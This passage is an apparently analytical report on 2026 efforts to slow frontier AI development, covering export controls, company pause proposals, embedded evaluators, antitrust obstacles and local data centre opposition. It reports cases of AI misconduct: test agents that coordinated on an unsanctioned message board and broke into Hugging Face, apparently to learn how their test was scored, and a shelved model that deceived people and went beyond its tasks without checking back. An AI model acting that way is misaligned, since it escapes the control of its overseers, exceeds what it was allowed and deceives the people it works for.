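The controls weaken the third premise, that another developer always steps in. A government can apparently keep a determined rival several months further behind than it would otherwise be, without the rival's consent. Z.AI's delay came partly from American companies making their models harder to learn from, which is some evidence that followers would slow down if the leaders did.

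However, a rival a few months behind can still overtake a leader that stops for a year. A five-month delay is also too short to refute the argument that AGI is inevitable. If AGI were three years away, five months would be about a seventh of the wait.

The evidence for the fourth premise, about enforcement, is mixed. The supply of chips is as concentrated as the theory says, and a handful of governments can decide who gets them. But possibly hundreds of thousands of chips reached China anyway, and American officials did not always try hard to stop them. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agency. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, after the reports came out. In 2025 the government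 had gone further and accepted a share of the revenue from chips it had previously blocked, which fits the second premise.

The controls were also a hard test of enforcement, because the buyers wanted to evade them and China's government had no reason to help. Tracking chips under a treaty that both governments had signed would be a different task.

### Do the controls help or hinder a joint slowdown?

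Anthropic and many other supporters of strict controls think the controls help slow AI development. As Rhodium Group describes their position, advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, but the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down alone. Strict controls would also give American negotiators something to trade, since China might accept limits on training in return for chips.

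Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the sales, but if Chinese factories succeed, the United States will lose much of its leverage, and foreign governments will find it harder to count China's chips. Rhodium estimates that strong Chinese production would cut the American advantage after a crackdown from 17-fold to 5-fold by 2030. Beijing has an incentive to accept slower progress now in order to build up domestic production, and it has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows the sale.

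China is developing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one purpose was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

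These rules would not slow AI development inside China, because they only govern who receives the technology. They could make it slightly harder for foreign companies to build on Chinese work. They would also give China's government a better record of what its companies have and where they deploy it, which it would need if it ever agreed to limits.

The greatest obstacle may be the terms on which both countries would slow down. If they froze their compute at present levels, the United States would keep an advantage of about seven to one, partly because of its export controls. Chinese officials could reasonably see the freeze as an extension of those controls. If Washington lifted the controls first so that China could catch up, it would give up the lead that makes its supporters willing to consider slowing down. A compromise might give China more chips in stages as it accepted limits on training,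 but American politicians would have to defend selling chips to a rival, and the November rule suggests they are moving the other way.

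## The AI companies' call to slow down in September 2026

Export controls are meant to slow a rival, but in 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began to say that their own companies should slow down too. The change is clearest at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable in January but by September was asking for one.

### The option of a pause

Anthropic took the first step on 4 June, when it published *When AI builds itself*. In it, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who runs the company's research institute, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. They said that no system could do this yet and that it was not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions were ready.

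Much of the evidence came from inside Anthropic. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

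Claude was less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a project in an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. A copy of Claude that was told how each project turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

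Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way everyone could check. A company that paused alone would change who was in front but achieve much less than a joint pause.

They accepted much of the inevitability argument. They wrote that whoever carried on during a pause might gain the lead, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They thought compliance could be checked in principle, but the systems for checking arms treaties took decades to build, and they did not expect to have that long with AI. They also said that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge both, which the 2023 letter had mostly left out.

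OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*).

### The July letter

The two companies moved closer in late July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

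Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a first-day count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent). Musk's AI company was notably absent.

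Many signatories of this letter, unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, had large training runs they could stop, but they asked for much less. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* described the letter as a call for a slowdown, although the signatories had asked only for the means to carry one out. Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the request was limited, since someone who thought it too early to slow down could still want to be ready to do so. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording hid how dangerous many signatories believed AI to be.

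Some signatories wanted the companies to act before any government did. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns.

### What convinced Amodei

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Puel (2026) noted the same day, in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, that Altman and Musk had quickly supported the essay. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported it within hours. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity.

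Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster this year, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

The second is an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was running in a test of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how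 the test was scored.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgement. He also argues that other companies should not treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, which is easier to support because similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

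He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not deceive anyone well or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He writes that studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

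### A plan in three steps

Amodei first proposes that each frontier company embed a team of evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR, and give them the kind of access that employees have. This would include offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

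Both companies have since begun doing this. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

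Puel writes that no AI company had previously committed to such measures without coordinating with others, but calls the measures modest. Evaluators do not slow development themselves, but they could give a company's rivals some reason to believe its promise to hold back. This partly answers the fourth premise of the inevitability argument, which concerns enforcement and checking. It works only for companies that give evaluators access, and evaluators can report a broken promise but cannot stop a training run.

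In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help, for legal reasons.

The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei sets out four levels, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
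2. tests of each model before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
4. a full pause.

The steps don't have to happen in order, and a government could accept the first level without the others. This makes the plan less fragile than an all-or-nothing treaty. But adopting only the first two levels would barely slow AI.

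### Does a slowdown cost much advantage?

In a passage quoted by ABC News, Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that reduced the potential destruction by capping the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

This is most plausible if both sides slow down. Suppose one country is six months ahead and both then halve their speed. The follower has the same distance to cover at half the speed, so the lead grows to twelve months. The leader gives up the chance that rapid self-improvement would turn a six-month lead into a permanent one. Amodei thinks that loss is acceptable. Someone who believes that the first country to automate AI research will dominate all the others would consider it enormous, but for the same reason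 the country behind would have a strong motive to accept the limit.

If the leader slows down alone, the rival catches up after

lead ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's. The table gives the result for a lead of six months, assuming that progress is otherwise steady.

| Leader's speed compared with the rival's | Rival catches up after | Delay to the frontier by then |
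|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 years | 6 months |
| 75% | 2 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 1 year | 6 months |
| 0% (a pause) | 6 months | 6 months |

The last column never changes because, by the time the rival catches up, the leader has given up progress equal to its original lead. Slowing more gently spreads the same delay over a longer period. Most estimates put Chinese models three to ten months behind American ones, so using up its lead would not give the United States the year or two that Amodei hopes for. China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because Chinese companies had fewer new American models to copy.

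### What he reversed and what he kept

| | January 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or pausing AI | Untenable | Infeasible and undesirable |
| Substantially slowing AI | Untenable | Necessary |
| Companies in democracies | If they all slowed, autocracies would carry on | Should agree on limits, with government help |
| Authoritarian states | No way to persuade them to stop | Worth seeking limited agreements that others can check |
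| American lead over China | Keep it | Keep it |

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development but not about pausing or stopping it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that he still considered a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks it can be safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In the same essay, he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

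In January Amodei said that a substantial slowdown was impossible, but the two reasons he gave in September were about why it was desirable. A faster and more dangerous technology is a better reason to slow down, but it doesn't make China easier to persuade unless its leaders see the same danger.

Other parts of the essay bear on whether a slowdown is possible. Amodei was now asking rivals for less than a stop, and he proposed a way to check compliance, at least inside companies. By mid-September the heads of three rival companies had responded to the essay by saying publicly that the pace should come down. These were only statements of intent, but they weaken the third premise, because the people best placed to take Anthropic's position said they did not want to race for it.

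### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to a few companies writing the rules. The worry is reasonable. A large company can absorb the cost of resident evaluators and safety tests more easily than a small one, and a limit on the rate of progress protects whoever is ahead when it begins. (Cohere has a commercial interest too, as one of the companies that would have to catch up.)

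The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, and that nothing about its future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he asks why an industry that caused the problem should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

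Amodei would presumably reply that his plan depends on governments, which he asks to require evaluators at every frontier company. Altman also welcomed federal safety standards. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 wrote their own rules at first, and a government agency took over the rules within two years. But that agency paid for most of the research, and no government has comparable power over companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

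The suspicion of commercial motives goes back to June. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market flotation on 1 June, three days before it published *When AI builds itself*, as the Miami Herald noted. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion. A warning that a product may soon be able to improve itself also advertises the product. Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, said that Anthropic wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of racing ahead with a technology it called dangerous and then asking the government to "save us from... you".

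These critics have a point about the June offer. Anthropic promised to slow down only if its rivals verifiably did, so it didn't have to do anything until they agreed. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared being overtaken would also make a conditional promise, so the wording doesn't reveal the motive. In September OpenAI said it would put off its own stock market listing that year while it continued its safety work, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. Motives matter most when a promise is voluntary. If evaluators can check a commitment and a law can enforce it, the public doesn't need to know whether its proposers were sincere.

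### Too much coordination, or too little slowing

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, pointed to the amount of coordination the plan requires. Some steps require far less than others. Any company can admit evaluators by itself, and an agreement among the American frontier companies involves only a handful of parties. Reaching an agreement with China is much harder. ABC News also lists domestic obstacles, including the profit motive and pushback from President Trump.

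Before they can coordinate, the companies have to agree on what they are limiting. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports choosing how fast AI develops but says that nobody knows what this means in practice. A limit on training compute would not account for better algorithms. A limit on new releases would not cover the models that companies use internally, which are the ones that speed up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies could monitor internal use, but until someone sets a numerical limit, they have nothing to compare it with, and a company can endorse pacing without knowing what it has agreed to.

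Other critics say the plan asks for too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop. He at first took Amodei to be proposing 50, but changed this to 85 after the November essay, in which Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Slowing down helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, so the two disagree partly about how much warning there will be. Amodei thinks today's models already show researchers a great deal about what could go wrong, while Häggström thinks nobody has any idea where the edge is.

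Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He says the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The table above supports his claim that the lead is too short. Nobody knows whether safety research needs one more year or ten, so he and Amodei are both guessing about how long a slowdown must last.

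### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

The second step of Amodei's plan may also be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to produce less much like an agreement to raise prices, because customers pay more or get less. If the largest carmakers agreed to delay their new cars by a year, they would be in serious legal trouble, and an agreement to delay better AI models looks similar.

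Good intentions may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

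A company can still slow down by itself. Rivals may jointly ask for a law that slows all of them, and obey it once it passes. They can often share safety research and agree on technical standards too. But antitrust law makes it risky for them to promise each other privately that each will hold back if the others do. Players need that assurance in the third of Grace's games, where building carries a 50 per cent chance of destruction and each player wants to hold back only if the other will.

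Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. They were probably talking about different things. OpenAI can test its own models for longer without permission, but it might need permission to agree with Anthropic to limit the pace of AI development.

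On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave alike, because each may have made the same decision independently. They will also have to show that they lost something, for instance by paying for a worse model than they would otherwise have had. One of the companies' best defences is that the September statements committed nobody to anything and delayed no model, which is awkward because their critics say the same.

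The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell companies which agreements the government would not challenge, but private customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. To be safe from such suits, companies that wanted a joint speed limit would need Congress to permit the agreement or impose the limit itself.

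## What the companies did to slow down by December 2026

In the twelve weeks after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI cancelled the release of one model. Anthropic postponed a training run and promised to wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had also endorsed a slower pace, but neither company appears to have announced a delay or waiting period.

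### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people expected a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

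GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a better Astra. That month OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI cancelled a major launch in the middle of a race, which is weak evidence against the premise that the rewards are too great for anyone to give up. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have made it a poor product, because businesses don't want to pay for an AI agent that deceives them or uses apps without permission. OpenAI might well have cancelled it even if Amodei had never written his essay.

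Cancelling a release also does not affect most of development. A company has already trained a model by the time it decides whether to sell it. Its researchers may still be able to use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one, and they may get some of the chips that would have served customers. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but that is not a promise to stop using a model internally.

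Delaying a release mainly affects outsiders. Customers wait longer, and rivals can't train on the model's answers until it is on sale, which may slow companies behind the leaders. If companies kept training but held back releases for a year, the public would see little progress while internal models moved further ahead of the released ones.

### What Anthropic postponed

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, covers training and internal use as well as releases. It outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five main elements:

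1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of employees.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
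5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports both points.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for Congress, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait that starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety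 and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. Anthropic had roughly 5,600 employees in July, so 100 people are less than 2 per cent of its staff, but probably a much larger share of the teams that train its models.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to protect the model's parameters better against theft and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Investors may have approved of the caution or doubted that it would slow the company much.

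In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong reader called Archimedes questioned whether the delay was real, asking if Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to switch to reinforcement learning anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose a false claim made so publicly.

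METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to settle the matter, but the public might not see their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on the removed evidence.

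### What a two-week wait adds up to

If no progress were made during each wait, 14 days per model would add up to 42 days over three generations and 140 days over ten. Häggström assumes six generations before AI becomes too capable for Anthropic to stop, which gives 84 days. He finds the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly" leaves him speechless. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days over the same six generations.

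Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic, and in two respects they are. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and he doesn't expect research to stop during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can carry on with their older models, so a wait costs them only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, a wait of w days costs

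w × (1 − 1/m) days.

A 14-day wait delays research by seven days if the model doubles the speed of research, and by less than three days if it increases the speed by only a quarter. The table gives the total delay over six generations.

| Wait per model | Research stops during the wait | New model doubles the speed | New model adds a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
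| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

Even these figures could be too high. If Anthropic normally spent ten days testing a new model before its researchers relied on it, the promise would add only four days. The total also depends on which models count as advancing the frontier. A company that improved its models in many small steps would wait more often, but each wait would hold back a smaller improvement.

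Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project got similar results from a much more detailed model of AI progress. They estimate that the 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, they make the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

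Häggström also assumes that a delay at Anthropic delays AGI by the same amount. Anthropic made its promise alone, and Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI didn't wait too, an 84-day delay might change which company reached AGI first but have little effect on when it was reached. A law covering every American frontier company would fix this, at least until Chinese companies caught up.

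The two-week wait also gives Anthropic's safety and security teams a head start, because they can use the new model before their colleagues who work on capabilities. If AI becomes very good at safety research, that head start could be worth more than the delay itself.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland and colleagues estimate that postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they suspect this estimate is slightly too low.

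Both can be right. The next model may well arrive six weeks late, which matters to customers who could choose a rival's. But research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it learns in the postponed run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of research makes the same chips about 13 per cent more productive. The delayed model would then be somewhat better, and its successor could still arrive on time. Anthropic's main permanent loss is the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

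By the same reasoning, the delay would slow Anthropic more if the chips stood idle, or if the researchers who would have run the training stopped working on capabilities. Anthropic is moving some staff off capabilities work, and that may slow it more than the six-week delay.

### Should Anthropic stop alone?

Häggström objects more fundamentally to Amodei's refusal to adopt even the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a position that people in AI safety were arguing about that November.

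Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with an example. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

The example assumes that stopping would not change anyone else's behaviour, which is the point in dispute. If stopping might instead shock governments into a joint slowdown, and AI would then have a 95 per cent chance of going well, stopping would be better if the chance of a joint slowdown were above 57 per cent. That threshold is high, but it falls quickly if the company is less sure of its own advantage. If AI had a 65 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic and a 60 per cent chance with a rival, a 14 per cent chance of a joint slowdown would be enough. So a company that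 thinks it is much safer than its rivals has a strong reason to carry on, but it isn't a neutral judge of how much safer it is.

### Months or years

Lifland and colleagues support most of Amodei's proposals, but they want a pause and an international deal because they think safety needs many years. Even with AI speeding up the research, they don't expect researchers to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence in the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. In his new essay, Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and rarely mentions international agreements, so they infer that he thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough.

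The two estimates rest on different ideas of what the work involves. As Mowshowitz describes it, Amodei's view is that companies can make AI acceptably safe through operational excellence and moderate caution. If disasters would come mainly from careless training, thin testing and weak security, a few more weeks on each model could remove much of the danger. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, often with its models' help. Progress of that kind adds up quickly. But if nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, companies could fix every fault they can find and still leave the main danger in place.

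OpenAI's experience this autumn fits either view. It found a deceptive model in September and by November had a successor it was willing to release, as one would expect if careful engineering is enough. A sceptic would reply that tests can't easily distinguish a model that deceives less from one that hides it better, and that current models are a limited guide to superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about what the law should limit. Amodei's fifth principle would stop a company when its models' capabilities had outrun their safety. Lifland and colleagues expect disputes over when that has happened, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. They prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could check more easily because chips are easier to count than risks are to assess. A cap would also slow a company before anyone had found a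 problem. That appeals to people who think safety needs years, but those who think most models can be made safe in weeks see it as wasteful.

By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the proposed 60-to-90-day wait would delay development by less than half a year, well short of even the year or two Amodei wanted. An agency could lengthen the wait, and his fifth principle could add more delay, but nobody can say how much until someone sets the thresholds.

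### Has the pace fallen?

As of December 2026, there is no sign that the companies have slowed down. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although it cancelled the model in between. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, but it is a cheaper companion to a stronger model. The number of releases is a poor measure of pace, because one new model may be a large step and another only a cheaper version of something older.

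OpenAI's pretraining loss is a better measure, but the change in it came before anyone promised to slow down. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the company's figures, and the lines met in February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay. The sevenfold acceleration from that point shows OpenAI's pace when the talk of slowing began.

The steep fall in loss may also be partly temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model code-named Spud appeared around March. The company then applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the curve will level off even if nobody deliberately slows down. A flatter curve in 2027 could then be mistaken for restraint when OpenAI had only finished catching up.

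The same doubt applies to Anthropic. METR estimated that in October the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the increase came from AI's own help. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On a general index of capability, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it made the same one-time improvement later, not because AI was starting to speed up its own development. Its models were improving faster in either case, but only AI's own help would make the pace keep rising.

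Loss and capability can also diverge. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. The recent break in OpenAI's loss figures does not appear in two general indices of capability. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

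The companies have at least begun to publish figures that outsiders could use to judge them. Pachocki released OpenAI's in November. They give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he argued that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Adopting the limits individually might also carry less antitrust risk than an agreement between companies.

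Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thinks limiting loss alone has serious drawbacks. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also spend the time before the next limit finding better ways to train.

Even with perfect measures, twelve weeks would be too short to detect a modest slowdown. OpenAI's loss falls by 0.156 a year, or about 0.036 in twelve weeks. If the company had slowed by a quarter, the loss would have fallen by 0.027. Someone would have to detect that 0.009 difference from the one or two new models a company might finish in that time, without knowing how good they would otherwise have been.

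According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest pretraining runs last three or four months, so a model released in November probably began training before the September essay or soon after it. If Anthropic starts its postponed run in January, pretraining will end in April or May at the earliest, with reinforcement learning and testing still to follow.

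## Data centre refusals and a proposed ban in the United States

AI companies can choose how fast they train models, but they need somewhere to put their chips and have to obey the law. Americans can therefore try to limit AI by pressing their local council to refuse a data centre or pressing Congress for a national limit. Local opposition has stopped many projects, but Congress has so far passed nothing that slows AI.

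### How residents stop a data centre

A developer usually needs local permission to build a data centre. If the land is zoned for farms or houses, the county board or city council has to rezone it or grant a special permit, normally after a public hearing. The developer also needs a power connection. The utility works out whether its lines and power stations can supply the site, which can take years, and state regulators decide how much of the cost falls on other customers. Opponents can object at each stage, sue, or vote out the officials who approved the project. They can also ask for a moratorium, in which a council or legislature stops approving data centres for a set time, often while it writes new rules.

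Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

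State politicians responded by filing more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban new data centres.

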